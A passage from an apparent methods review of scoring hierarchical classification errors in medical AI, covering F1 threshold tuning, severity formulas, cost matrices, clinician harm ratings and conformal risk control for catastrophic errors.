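Because the thresholds maximize F1, they tend to make weak models report too many labels. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* proves that, for a label whose probabilities are reliable, the best threshold is half the highest F1 the model can reach on that label. A model that can reach an F1 of only 0.14 should therefore report the label whenever its probability is above 7%. In that paper's case study, a program tagged biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853. With thresholds tuned for macro F1, it assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test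 articles.

A model that reports every label on every image gets an F1 of $2b/(1+b)$ on a label that a share $b$ of images has. With the image counts that Coelho de Castro and colleagues published for their 24 groups of findings, this gives a macro F1 of about 9% on all studies and 13% on the abnormal ones. These figures are approximate because some images have two findings from one group. CLIP, PubMedCLIP and MedCLIP scored between 9.7% and 14.0%, which is little better than reporting everything, if Schaper and colleagues averaged F1 over a similar list. They don't specify the list, and it matters a lot, because reporting everything gets only about 3% when F1 is averaged over the 83 separate findings in those groups.

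MedCLIP's other results are also consistent with this. Its F1 has the narrowest interval of the five, as we would expect if its score depended mostly on how common each label is. Its distance score is almost zero, and Schaper and colleagues note that this score penalizes false positives more than the overlap score does when a model reports many labels from the right branch. A model that reported one or two labels near the truth would have received partial credit.

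In the chance table, random guessing matches MedSigLIP's 19.5% CAE rate with two or three labels per image, CLIP's with about ten, and MedCLIP's with about thirteen. These figures assume two true findings per study, close to the average for abnormal studies in PadChest-GR. A CAE rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of labels per image. MedSigLIP's match with chance doesn't mean it is guessing, since its F1 is far better than the other models'.

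Tuning thresholds to maximize F1 can lead a model to predict far too many labels, as a study from another field shows. In *GHiML*, Xu, Ayyagari and colleagues (2026) trained models to label seafloor photographs using a tree of 293 kinds of marine life, and chose a separate threshold for each label to maximize F1. Their combined image-and-text model predicted an average of 10.2 labels per image, while the true average was 2.3. If one pairs each true label with its best match and ignores the other predictions, the average similarity looks excellent, at 0.84 out of 1. Hierarchical F1, which penalizes extra labels, is 0.39.

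They also asked a vision-language model to label the images directly, with the permitted labels listed in the prompt. It returned about seven times as many labels as the annotators, and in the worst case 148 labels for an image that had one. That model writes text instead of comparing scores with a threshold, so this result is weaker evidence about MedCLIP or CLIP.

The main alternative explanation is that models with low CAE rates often predict no labels, and the paper doesn't count those cases as CAEs. That would also explain their poor scores, but it fits poorly with the claim that the CAE rate is monotonic and with tuning thresholds for F1, which tends to lower them for weak models. If predicting no labels does count as a CAE, MedCLIP's rate of 0.2% means that it predicted at least one label for nearly every image. Adding columns for the average number of predicted labels and the share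 of cases with none would settle the question.

### A sum over pairs

Srivastava and Mishra tried to grade multi-label mistakes instead of sorting cases into catastrophic and not. For each image, they take the set $I$ of false positives and the set $J$ of missed labels, add up the height of the lowest common ancestor for every pair, and divide by the number of missed labels:

$$S = \frac{1}{|J|} \sum_{i \in I} \sum_{j \in J} \text{height}(\text{LCA}(i,j))$$

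For a single fracture called a nodule, the formula correctly gives 3 in the example tree, but it goes wrong with more labels. Suppose an X-ray shows a fracture and a nodule, and the model reports osteopenia and hyperinflated lung. These are two near misses, one in each branch. But the formula also pairs osteopenia with nodule and hyperinflated lung with fracture, so the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8, and dividing by the two missed labels gives 4. Two near misses therefore get a worse score than one fracture called a nodule.

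Kosmopoulos and colleagues describe, as an extreme case, measures that use every pair of predicted and true labels. Under their own minimum-penalty pairing, each of the two near misses would have a height of 1.

The severity is also undefined when the model misses nothing. If it reports a fracture correctly but adds a false nodule, $J$ is empty and the formula gives 0 divided by 0. If the model reports nothing on an X-ray with a fracture, the severity is 0, the best possible grade, because there are no false positives to add up.

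Srivastava and Mishra applied the formula to seven standard image networks on CheXpert, whose tree has a height of 2. They compared ordinary training with two methods for making mistakes milder. The first, conditional risk minimization (CRM), is the method of Karthik and colleagues, which leaves the network alone and adjusts its predictions using the tree. The second is hierarchical cross-entropy, the training method of Bertinetto and colleagues. The average severities were:

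| Network | Ordinary training | With CRM | With hierarchical cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.37 | 8.75 | 5.97 |
| ResNet50 | 1.48 | 10.93 | 5.98 |
| DenseNet121 | 2.29 | 10.06 | 5.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.83 | 9.42 | 6.04 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 2.03 | 10.15 | 6.38 |
| WideResNet50 | 2.29 | 11.04 | 6.23 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 1.71 | 10.63 | 6.23 |

Both methods seem to make severity much worse. Srivastava and Mishra suggest that this is because the methods were designed for trees in which only the leaves are labels, while in CheXpert the nodes above them can be labels too.

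The formula suggests a simpler explanation. In this tree, every pair of different labels has a common ancestor at height 1 or 2. Each missed label is paired with every false positive, and the division by $|J|$ cancels the number of missed labels. So for any image with at least one missed label,

$$|I| \le S \le 2\,|I|$$

The severity is the number of false positives multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2. For ResNet50, an average severity of 1.48 therefore means between 0.7 and 1.5 false positives per scored image. After CRM, the average of 10.93 means between 5.5 and 10.9, on a task with only 14 labels. The number of false positives rose at least 3.7-fold with CRM, even if every mistake was as mild as possible before and as severe as possible after. With hierarchical cross-entropy, it at least doubled. It is impossible to tell from these figures whether the typical mistake moved closer to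 the truth or further away.

The way they adapted the methods may explain the extra labels. For CRM, they multiplied a matrix of tree heights by the predicted probabilities and used the results as new scores. Each new score sums contributions from many labels, so it is no longer a probability, and many more labels could pass a threshold meant for probabilities. For hierarchical cross-entropy, they kept only one positive label per training image and set the others to zero.

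The F1 scores are hard to reconcile with these error counts. ResNet50's F1 was 0.71 both before and after CRM. With 5.5 false positives and at least one missed label per image, an F1 of 0.71 would require about eight correct labels on each image, far more than most chest X-rays have. The F1 scores may come from different thresholds or be averaged over different images.

Srivastava and Mishra also conclude that simpler networks with lower AUROC tend to make less severe errors than complex ones, but their table doesn't support this. With ordinary training, MobileNetV2 has the lowest AUROC and the highest severity, while ResNet50, a larger network, has the lowest severity.

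### Charging for extra labels

Xu and colleagues propose a score, $d_{\text{inv}}$, that avoids most of these problems. It pairs true and predicted labels one to one, choosing the pairing with the greatest total similarity. A pair's similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the path length between the two labels to the longest path from the true label to anywhere in the tree. A true label with no partner gets 0. The score is the average similarity over the true labels, multiplied by a penalty for surplus predictions, so an empty prediction scores 0. At the default setting, the penalty roughly halves the score for each surplus label.

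Here are the three graded scores for the X-ray with one fracture. Hierarchical F1 leaves out the root.

| Predicted labels | Severity sum (lower is better) | Hierarchical F1 (higher is better) | $d_{\text{inv}}$ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Osteopenia | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Fracture and osteopenia | Undefined | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Fracture and nodule | Undefined | 0.67 | 0.50 |
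| All five findings | Undefined | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reporting all five findings scores almost zero on $d_{\text{inv}}$ but nearly 0.5 on hierarchical F1. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern on a small tree of their own, where reporting every leaf scored 0.06 on $d_{\text{inv}}$ and 0.44 on hierarchical F1. They argue that hierarchical F1 is too lenient because wrong labels that share ancestors with the true labels add few new nodes to the predicted set.

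But $d_{\text{inv}}$ is poorly suited to this purpose because its penalty depends on the number of surplus labels and not on where they are in the taxonomy. A false osteopenia next to a correct fracture gets the same penalty as a false nodule, whereas hierarchical F1 scores the two cases 0.86 and 0.67. The size of the penalty is also a judgment. Xu and colleagues set it at one half partly because annotators of seafloor images often miss things, which makes some surplus labels correct. Radiology reports have the same problem to some extent, as the blank labels in CheXpert show.

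Neither score replaces a count of cross-branch errors. Counted by label, the false nodule next to the correct fracture adds one such error and the false osteopenia adds none, and there is no penalty to tune. A team can divide the count by the number of labels the model reported or by the number of images, but should publish both totals, because a model that reports more labels usually makes more cross-branch errors per image, even if each label is just as likely to be right.

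## Checking whether distance in the tree matches harm to patients

Grading mistakes by a taxonomy assumes that confusing two labels is more harmful the farther apart they are in the tree. Schaper and colleagues make this assumption explicit, writing that confusing cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) with an enlarged cardiac silhouette is far less harmful than confusing a rib fracture with a pleural effusion. This sounds reasonable, but the paper reports no clinician ratings for these pairs or any others. The first pair is also an easy case, since the two labels describe almost the same appearance.

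Lim and colleagues make the same assumption for ICD-10, where diseases in one branch tend to share an organ, a mechanism or a cause. They offer case studies as clinical validation. The real test is whether their scores correlate with clinical utility in actual health records, and they leave that to future work.

The height grade that Bertinetto and colleagues used comes from ImageNet, where a mistake meant, at worst, a mislabeled photograph.

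### Where the harm of a confusion comes from

Suppose a doctor acts on a model's label $j$ when the truth is $i$. A rough way to write the harm is

$$c(i \to j) = m_i + a_j - s_{ij}$$

where $m_i$ is the harm of missing $i$, $a_j$ is the harm of acting on a false $j$, and $s_{ij}$ is the harm avoided because the care for $j$ happens to help with $i$ as well. The case for tree distance concerns only the last term. If labels in one branch lead to similar tests and treatments, $s_{ij}$ is large for near misses and small for cross-branch errors. The tree has no information about the other two terms, which depend on how dangerous each finding is.

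Even the last term can be hard to judge. Calling a fracture osteopenia directs attention to the bones, which supports grading the error as mild. But osteopenia usually leads to a bone density test of the hip and spine, which would not show a broken rib, whereas a nodule usually leads to a chest CT scan, which would show it, though perhaps months later.

### Dangerous mistakes inside one branch

In a tree organised by cell type, melanoma and nevus are in the same branch, so confusing them counts as a small error even though their treatments are opposite. *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2023) lists the best management for seven kinds of skin lesion: excision for melanoma and most basal cell carcinomas, local therapy for actinic keratosis (a precancerous condition), and dismissal for nevi and three other benign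 lesions. A doctor who follows the model would still remove a melanoma misclassified as a basal cell carcinoma, but would leave one misclassified as a nevus untreated.

*Skin-R1* (2025), a dermatology model that learns from rewards, shows how a cell-type tree can value the wrong thing. One of its paths runs from neoplasm through melanocytic and melanoma to superficial spreading melanoma, and an answer on the path earns more the deeper it is. Answering "melanoma" for this cancer earns 0.5625 and answering "melanocytic" earns 0.375. The second answer is also true of every ordinary mole, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to operate. (The reward for answering "nevus" is 0, because nevus is not on the path.)

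Researchers sometimes describe such confusions as mild because the lesions look alike. *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) reports that its system classified 10 melanomas as nevi and 30 nevi as melanomas, even after setting aside the cases with the most uncertain predictions. The paper describes it as encouraging that most errors are between "clinically similar lesion types", meaning similar in pigment, colour and borders. That similarity explains the errors but doesn't reduce the harm to the ten patients whose melanomas were missed.

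Chest X-rays have the same problem. In the example tree, nodule and hyperinflated lung are both pulmonary patterns, so mistaking a nodule for hyperinflated lung has a height of 1, the mildest grade possible, even though it could leave an early cancer without follow-up. In ICD-10, angina (I20) and a heart attack (I21) are in the same small section of the circulatory chapter, so sending a patient home with a diagnosis of stable angina during a heart attack would also count as a mild error.

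Shortcuts in scoring software can change these grades by accident. *Dr. Assistant* (2026) scores the similarity of two ICD-10 codes from 1.0 for an exact match down to 0.2 for the same chapter and 0 for anything further apart, and it identifies the chapter by the first letter of the code. Melanoma (C43) and nevus (D22) are in the same chapter, which spans both letters, but they get a similarity of 0. Confusing them deserves a harsh grade, but they get one here only because of how the codes are lettered.

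### Reasonable answers in another branch

Doctors often have to consider diseases from several branches at once. Lim and colleagues describe a patient with a spontaneous rib fracture and severe chest pain. Her reference diagnoses are the fracture, bronchitis, whooping cough, pulmonary embolism and heart attack, which come from four ICD-10 chapters. Lim and colleagues praise MedGemma for listing the embolism and the heart attack, which they call critical emergencies. But a heart attack and a rib fracture are in different chapters, so by chapter they are as far apart as migraine and influenza.

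HDF1 gives credit for these answers only because the reference list includes them. If the patient's final diagnosis were the only true answer, both would be cross-chapter errors. For the patient with bronchiectasis, GPT-4o and MediPhi each listed pulmonary embolism beside pneumonia, a common pairing when someone has trouble breathing. Her reference list has nothing from the circulatory chapter, so the embolism counted as a cross-chapter error and earned no credit.

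A cross-branch answer is more worrying when it is the only answer than when it is one item on a list of things to rule out. A chest X-ray model that reports a single finding gives the reader no other possibility to consider, so the assumption that distance in the tree matches harm probably holds better for the CAE rate than for ranked lists of diagnoses.

### The same distance in both directions

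Calling a nodule a fracture and calling a fracture a nodule both get a height of 3. The first may leave a lung cancer untreated, while the second probably leads to a scan, some anxiety and a late diagnosis of a broken rib that would usually have healed anyway.

*Dr. Assistant* makes the same distinction in its text. It treats a missed condition as a severe safety risk because nobody addresses the true disease, whereas a physician can rule out a false alarm. But its similarity score stays the same when the predicted and true conditions are swapped, so only reporting precision and recall separately can show the difference.

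False alarms also do harm. Yao and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors overdiagnosed 49.7% of the melanomas they found in white men in 2018, and note that overdiagnosis causes anxiety and unnecessary procedures. So a harm score needs a separate entry for each direction of error, and neither should be zero.

### Expected cost

A cost matrix has one row per true label and one column per predicted label, with zeros on the diagonal. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of cases with true label $i$ and predicted label $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is the cost of that confusion, the expected cost per case is

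$$EC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} n_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

The mean height over all cases is an expected cost, where $c_{ij}$ is the height of the lowest common ancestor of classes $i$ and $j$. A team that grades by height has therefore chosen a cost matrix, which clinicians may or may not agree with.

This example uses a cell-type tree with two levels below the root, where melanoma and nevus share a branch and basal cell carcinoma is in another. The table shows four kinds of mistake, with ten of each. The costs are illustrative and not taken from a study, but they are based on the treatments that Barata and colleagues list.

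| True lesion | Model's label | Treatment needed | Treatment given | Height | Cost | Ten mistakes by height | Ten mistakes by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Nevus | Excise | Dismiss | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | Excise | Excise | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Nevus | Excise | Dismiss | 2 | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| Nevus | Melanoma | Dismiss | Excise | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

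Ten melanomas called basal cell carcinoma are twice as bad as ten melanomas called nevi when measured by height, but one fifth as bad when measured by cost. Their cost is 2 rather than 0 because the two cancers need different surgical margins and follow-up. The exact numbers matter little. The order by height is right only if calling a melanoma a nevus does less harm than calling it another cancer that surgeons also remove, and it is hard to see why it would.

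Other comparisons do depend on the numbers. In the uncertainty-aware skin system, the 10 missed melanomas would have a total harm score of 100, and the 30 false alarms a total of 30. The false alarms would do more harm overall only if each were more than a third as harmful as a missed melanoma. A team can publish this break-even ratio and let readers judge for themselves.

*Metrics reloaded* recommends expected cost or weighted Cohen's kappa when some confusions are worse than others. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed cost to the cost of random predictions with the same totals for each label, so it corrects for chance, unlike plain expected cost.

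That correction can matter a lot, as a cost matrix for triage shows. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) tests language models on decisions in Nigerian primary care, where a patient can be treated at the clinic, referred the same day or referred immediately. Its costs are:

| Patient needs | Model: treat here | Model: refer today | Model: refer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment here | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Referral today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
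| Referral now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

Treating an emergency at the clinic has a cost of 20, while sending a stable patient off as an emergency has a cost of 3, because it fills up hospitals. Under the benchmark, a model is viable for deployment if its average cost is below 1.5. Suppose that 75% of patients need treatment at the clinic, 20% need referral the same day and 5% need it immediately. A rule that refers everyone the same day has an average cost of 0.75 + 0.40, or 1.15, so it passes even though its weighted kappa is exactly 0. A report of expected cost should therefore also give the cost of the best constant answer.

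### Filling in the matrix

*Pandora's Regret* (2026) uses American billing codes to price the work-up for each suspected diagnosis. A suspected nevus, actinic keratosis or one of two other kinds of lesion leads to one dermatologist visit, at $75.15. Suspected melanoma leads to the same visit plus an excisional biopsy. These prices are objective and easy to update, but they cover only the false alarms, the $a_j$ in the formula above, and not the cost of a melanoma that nobody works up.

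Barata and colleagues instead had three dermatologists agree on a table of rewards and penalties for each combination of true and predicted diagnosis, with the heaviest penalties for missing the most dangerous cancers. The researchers started with an ordinary image classifier trained on 10,015 images. They used the table to train a second model on top of it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, and tested both models on 1,511 new images.

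The ordinary model recognised 105 of the 171 melanomas (61.4%) and the adjusted one recognised 136 (79.5%). Correct answers on basal cell carcinoma rose from 74 to 81 out of 93, and average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 79.2%. The ordinary model had classified most of the newly caught melanomas as nevi. A score based on a cell-type tree would have treated those as the mildest errors, so it would have given little reason to fix them.

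The changes also helped doctors. In a study with 89 dermatologists, 68.0% of diagnoses were correct without AI, 75.3% with the ordinary model and 79.9% with the adjusted one. The dermatologists made the best management decision 57.4%, 61.7% and 65.3% of the time, respectively.

The researchers then collected separate tables and decision thresholds from ten experts, reflecting their judgments about harm, and used the median values. On 307 lesions that needed treatment, the ordinary model's top answer led to the wrong management in 21.8% of cases. The reward-trained model cut this to 13.4%, and applying the experts' thresholds to the ordinary model, without retraining it, cut it to 5.2%.

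A third test, on 524 patients with many moles, shows that the right penalty for a confusion depends on follow-up. The 55 melanomas in this group were all at a very early stage, and the experts set only a moderate penalty for watching one instead of removing it, since the doctor would look again soon. The same mistake should carry a much higher penalty at a single visit with no follow-up. A cost matrix should therefore be labeled with the setting it is for.

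The tables reflect only physicians' views, which Barata and colleagues list as a limitation. Patients might weigh a scar against a small risk of cancer differently.

### How clinicians grade severity, and how well they agree

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 asked people with clinical training to grade mistakes directly. The studies differ in what they graded and how they measured agreement.

*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 language models on 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. Raters judged 72% of 572 errors to be moderate or high in clinical severity, but their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic, was 0.02, about what chance would produce. The 72% figure therefore depends heavily on who did the rating, and a correlation between these grades and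 tree distance would mean very little, whatever the result.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, got much better agreement between raters. They took 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and listed 4,249 actions the doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. A panel of 29 physicians gave 12,747 ratings, three for each action, on a scale that combines a standard method for judging whether care is appropriate with the World Health Organization's definitions of harm. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.

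That is a looser test than kappa, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the difference in tasks probably matters, because the physicians in the NOHARM study judged a specific action for a specific patient, while the raters of the radiology answers had to imagine the consequences of a wrong answer to an exam question.

High agreement between raters can also make a severity scale look more reliable than it is. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) graded errors in descriptions of 856 chest X-rays by six AI models. Level 1 means no clinical impact, level 2 an unnecessary follow-up, and level 3 the wrong treatment or a missed finding. A language model assigned the levels, and two of the researchers, who have training in clinical informatics, checked a sample. Their grades were within one level of the model's 97.1% of the time, but two raters picking at random on a three-level scale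 would be within one level of each other 78% of the time. Two AI judges agreed on which errors were level 3 in 76.1% of cases.

How a study settles disagreements between raters also affects its results. The 2026 study *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* asked clinicians to grade harmful suggestions on the WHO scale of none, mild, moderate, severe and death. When two clinicians disagreed, the study kept the more severe grade. This rule is cautious, but it pushes grades upwards. If each of two raters independently calls a moderate error severe 20% of the time, the rule labels it severe 36% of the time.

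### Harm that no pair of labels describes

Wu and colleagues found that more than 80% of severe errors were omissions, in which the model left out something the patient needed. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the models they tested. Tree distance is measured between two labels, so it cannot be computed for an omission when the model gives no wrong label in place of the right one.

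The reverse problem occurs with healthy patients. In HalluCXR, 51.9% of the errors on normal X-rays were level 3, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% on abnormal ones. The 51.9% may be somewhat inflated, since one of the prompts asked for possible diagnoses even when the image was normal. Wang and Li give the example of a model that invents a pneumothorax, which could lead a doctor to insert an unnecessary chest tube. The distance from "no finding" to pneumothorax depends entirely on where someone put "no finding" in the tree.

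Three other 2026 papers keep harm separate from how wrong an answer is. In *MTDiag*, Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) propose testing diagnostic conversations with a distance between ICD-10 codes and a separate Harm Index. The index has one tier each for recommending a treatment the patient must not have, delaying urgent care and leaving out critical advice. In their example, a patient has giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness, and the model diagnoses a tension headache. This mistake is serious on both measures because the codes are in different chapters and urgent care is delayed. The two measures would disagree on the angina example, where the codes are close but the delay could be fatal. Chouayfati and colleagues have not yet scored a set of models on both measures, so there is no data on how often they disagree.

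*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) rates each decision on clinical validity from 0 to 2 and on potential harm from 0 to 3, using criteria developed with cardiologists and surgeons. It keeps the two scores separate because an unjustified test can be unacceptable but harmless, while a defensible treatment can carry real risk. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) also flag safety-critical errors separately. They cite H-DDx for scoring diagnostic reasoning but not for scoring safety, which seems right. Nobody has yet tested whether different raters would use their rubric consistently.

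### The missing study

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have correlated distance in a medical label tree with clinicians' ratings of harm. The closest work is a side analysis in *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), which tests whether language models give in to patients who insist on a wrong diagnosis. To grade the patients' beliefs from nearly right to far-fetched, the study first tried the distance between disease names in CODER, a model that represents medical terms as points in a numerical space.

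The designers checked whether diseases further apart in CODER also had less similar symptoms. The relationship was very weak, with a rank correlation of 0.05 on 1,138 diseases from one question set and 0.08 on 786 from another, so they gave up on distance. This is only indirect evidence about taxonomies, since CODER is not a tree and similar symptoms are not the same as low harm. Still, a sensible-looking distance between diseases can have almost no relation to a clinical property it is supposed to represent.

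### A test that a team can run

The study would not be expensive. For a tree with four heights, like the one Schaper and colleagues built, it could go as follows.

1. Sample 30 pairs of labels at each height, for 120 pairs in total. Include the confusions that the model actually makes, and mark which pairs came from the model and which from random sampling.
2. Write both directions of each pair as a short case, giving 240 cases. Each one should describe the patient, the true finding, the reported finding and who will act on the report.
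3. Ask at least three clinicians to rate the likely harm of each case on the WHO scale, in random order. They should not see the tree, the height or the name of the model. At a minute per case, this takes each of them four hours.
4. Measure their agreement before averaging anything, with weighted kappa and the raw table of ratings. If agreement is near chance, rewrite the cases and start again.
5. Compute the rank correlation between height and the median rating, and list the pairs where the two disagree most.

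The rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. The example tree, whose five findings give 20 directed confusions, shows what values to expect. Suppose the raters score harm from 0 (none) to 4 (death) and consider only which finding the model missed. They give 3 for a nodule, 2 for a fracture or an effusion, and 1 for osteopenia or hyperinflated lung. The rank correlation between harm and height is then −0.04. If the raters also subtract one point for mistakes of height 1, because the reader is at least looking at the right tissue, the correlation rises to 0.28.

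So the correlation can be modest even when nearness does reduce harm, because harm depends more on how dangerous the missed finding is. A team should also compare ratings within each true label. In the second scenario, every height-1 mistake is rated exactly one point milder than the other mistakes on the same finding, but the overall correlation of 0.28 obscures this.

Noisy ratings lower the measured correlation further. If the averaged ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.7. The estimate also depends on sample size. With 120 independent pairs, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.45, and the actual interval would be wider because many pairs share a label and so are not independent.

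### Can a panel rate thousands of pairs?

The main argument for using the tree anyway is that clinicians could not realistically rate every confusion. A taxonomy of 117 nodes has 6,786 pairs, or 13,572 when both directions count. With three raters, that is more than 40,000 judgments, and a new label would add hundreds more. A tree provides a grade for every pair without any of these judgments, and the grades do not depend on which clinicians are available.

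This is a good reason to keep the tree, but a weaker reason not to ask clinicians for ratings. The 24 groups of findings in PadChest-GR form only 552 directed pairs, which would take 1,656 judgments with three raters. With the same number of raters, rating every directed pair of the 83 separate findings in those groups would take about 20,400 judgments, 1.6 times as many as Wu and colleagues collected. Most of these confusions never happen. A model that makes 200 mistakes on a test set can produce at most 200 different confusions, so a team can rate the ones it observes and add to the list when it tests another model.

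The formula for harm can further reduce the raters' work. If they score how bad it is to miss each finding and how bad it is to report it falsely, 83 findings need 166 scores instead of one for each of the 6,806 ordered pairs. The tree can then supply a default for the remaining term, $s_{ij}$, the benefit of being nearly right, which tree distance most plausibly measures. Raters would check a sample of pairs to see whether the formula matches their overall judgment.

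However well tree distance correlates with harm, some errors need to count as severe regardless of their height in the tree. A simple rule is to list every directed pair of labels that at least two of three clinicians rate as severe or worse, and to publish the number of these errors next to the CAE rate. Melanoma called nevus would almost certainly be on the list, and nodule called hyperinflated lung probably would be too. The list should only add errors to the count. Teams should report cross-branch errors that their panel considers harmless separately, because removing them would be an easy way to lower their own rate.

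In multi-label data, the team may be able to shorten the list. If missing a nodule is severe whatever the model reports instead, every pair that starts with nodule will be on the list, and the team can replace all of those pairs with the false-negative rate for nodules.

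## Setting the decision rule to limit severe errors

The easiest way to avoid severe errors is to change the rule that turns a model's scores into labels, without changing the model. A team can do this in an afternoon with any model that outputs scores, but the rule can only trade one kind of error for another.

### The best F1 with at most 1% catastrophic errors

The usual procedure tries many thresholds on a validation set and keeps the one with the highest F1. Schaper and colleagues do the same but consider only thresholds whose CAE rate on the validation set is at most 1%. The table gives the test results, in percent, for their five zero-shot models before and after adding this condition.

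| Model | CAE rate | Macro F1 | Distance score | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 19.5 → 0.9 | 22.35 → 17.93 | 21.49 → 8.24 | 43.23 → 31.65 |
| BiomedCLIP | 11.6 → 2.4 | 15.36 → 14.75 | 8.71 → 6.98 | 40.30 → 37.57 |
| CLIP | 0.5 → 1.5 | 11.51 → 10.14 | 3.43 → 2.32 | 33.27 → 34.56 |
| PubMedCLIP | 1.5 → 2.2 | 9.68 → 10.09 | 2.48 → 3.61 | 37.64 → 38.55 |
| MedCLIP | 0.2 → 0.7 | 14.04 → 13.99 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 24.52 → 24.45 |

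The condition works best for MedSigLIP, whose CAE rate falls by a factor of about 20. However, its F1 falls by a fifth and its distance score by more than three fifths. The drop in distance score suggests that the new threshold is lower and the model now reports many more labels per image. MedSigLIP still has the best F1 of the five models, and only MedCLIP has a lower CAE rate.

BiomedCLIP, PubMedCLIP and CLIP all end with CAE rates above the 1% limit. One likely reason is that their thresholds met the limit on the validation set by chance. With 500 validation studies, a 1% limit allows five CAEs. A threshold with a true CAE rate of 1.5% produces five or fewer about one time in four, and one with a true rate of 2% does so about one time in fifteen. The search makes such a chance pass more likely because it tries many thresholds.

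Luck is a poorer explanation for the three models whose rate went up. If the threshold with the best F1 already meets the limit on the validation set, the procedure should return the same threshold. If it does not, and the CAE rate falls whenever the threshold falls, as Schaper and colleagues claim, the procedure has to choose a lower threshold, which cannot raise the rate on any set of images. The rate should therefore never rise, so either the two procedures differed in something besides the condition, such as the list of thresholds they tried, or the claim about the CAE rate is wrong. The paper doesn't discuss the increases.

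### Does a lower threshold always mean fewer catastrophic errors?

It depends on how the evaluator counts. Suppose a model reads 200 abnormal X-rays at four thresholds:

| Threshold | Nothing reported | Only wrong branches | At least one correct branch | CAE rate, silence counted | CAE rate, silence not counted | Cross-branch false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 180 | 5 | 15 | 92.5% | 2.5% | 6 |
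| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 110 | 45% | 15% | 45 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 20 | 170 | 15% | 10% | 140 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 198 | 1% | 1% | 620 |

The CAE rate falls with every lower threshold, as Schaper and colleagues claim, only if predicting no label counts as a CAE. Otherwise the rate rises before it falls, and a 3% limit would accept both a threshold of 0.8, where the model predicts almost no labels, and a threshold of 0.1, where it adds an average of three cross-branch false labels per image.

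Raising the threshold increases the rate of catastrophic abstraction errors (CAEs) and reduces the number of cross-branch false labels. A limit on the CAE rate sets the highest threshold a team may use, and a limit on cross-branch false labels sets the lowest. If the lowest is above the highest, no threshold meets both limits and the team needs a better model.

### A limit that allows for luck

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a correction for luck in the validation set. Their method assumes a setting $\lambda$ that makes the output more cautious as it increases. In this case $\lambda$ is 1 minus the threshold, so a higher $\lambda$ means more labels. The team sets aside $n$ calibration cases that it did not use for training. If $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on those cases, $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\alpha$ is the limit, the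 method chooses

$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}$$

For CAEs, the loss on a case is 1 or 0, so $B$ is 1. With $k$ errors among the calibration cases, the condition becomes

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra 1 in the numerator is the worst possible loss for the next patient. The proof treats that patient as equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ cases, so a limit on the average loss over all of them also limits that patient's expected loss.

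With 500 calibration cases and a 1% limit, $k+1$ can be at most 5.01, which allows four errors instead of five. With 98 cases, even zero errors gives 1/99, which is above 1%, so at least 99 cases are needed. With fewer, the method falls back on the most cautious setting, reporting every label on every image, which meets the limit but is useless.

The team can find the threshold directly from the calibration scores. For each calibration case, it records the highest score the model gave to any label in a branch with a true finding. The case is a CAE, counting silence as one, whenever the threshold is above that score. The team sorts the 500 scores and uses the fifth lowest as its threshold, so only four cases fail. Any lower threshold also satisfies the guarantee, so the team can still search below this one for the best F1. This keeps the idea of Schaper and colleagues and makes the 1% limit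 apply to new patients.

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so any one set can still give a threshold that is too lenient. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that the model misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits went over the limit.

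With a 1% limit and 500 cases, the chosen threshold's true CAE rate would exceed 1.5% in about one calibration in eight. A team must allow fewer errors to be 95% confident that its own threshold is within the limit. The last column is calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Calibration cases | Errors allowed by a plain 1% limit | Errors allowed by conformal risk control | Errors allowed for 95% confidence |
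|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0 | No threshold qualifies | No threshold qualifies |
| 99 | 0 | 0 | No threshold qualifies |
| 299 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 500 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 19 | 12 |

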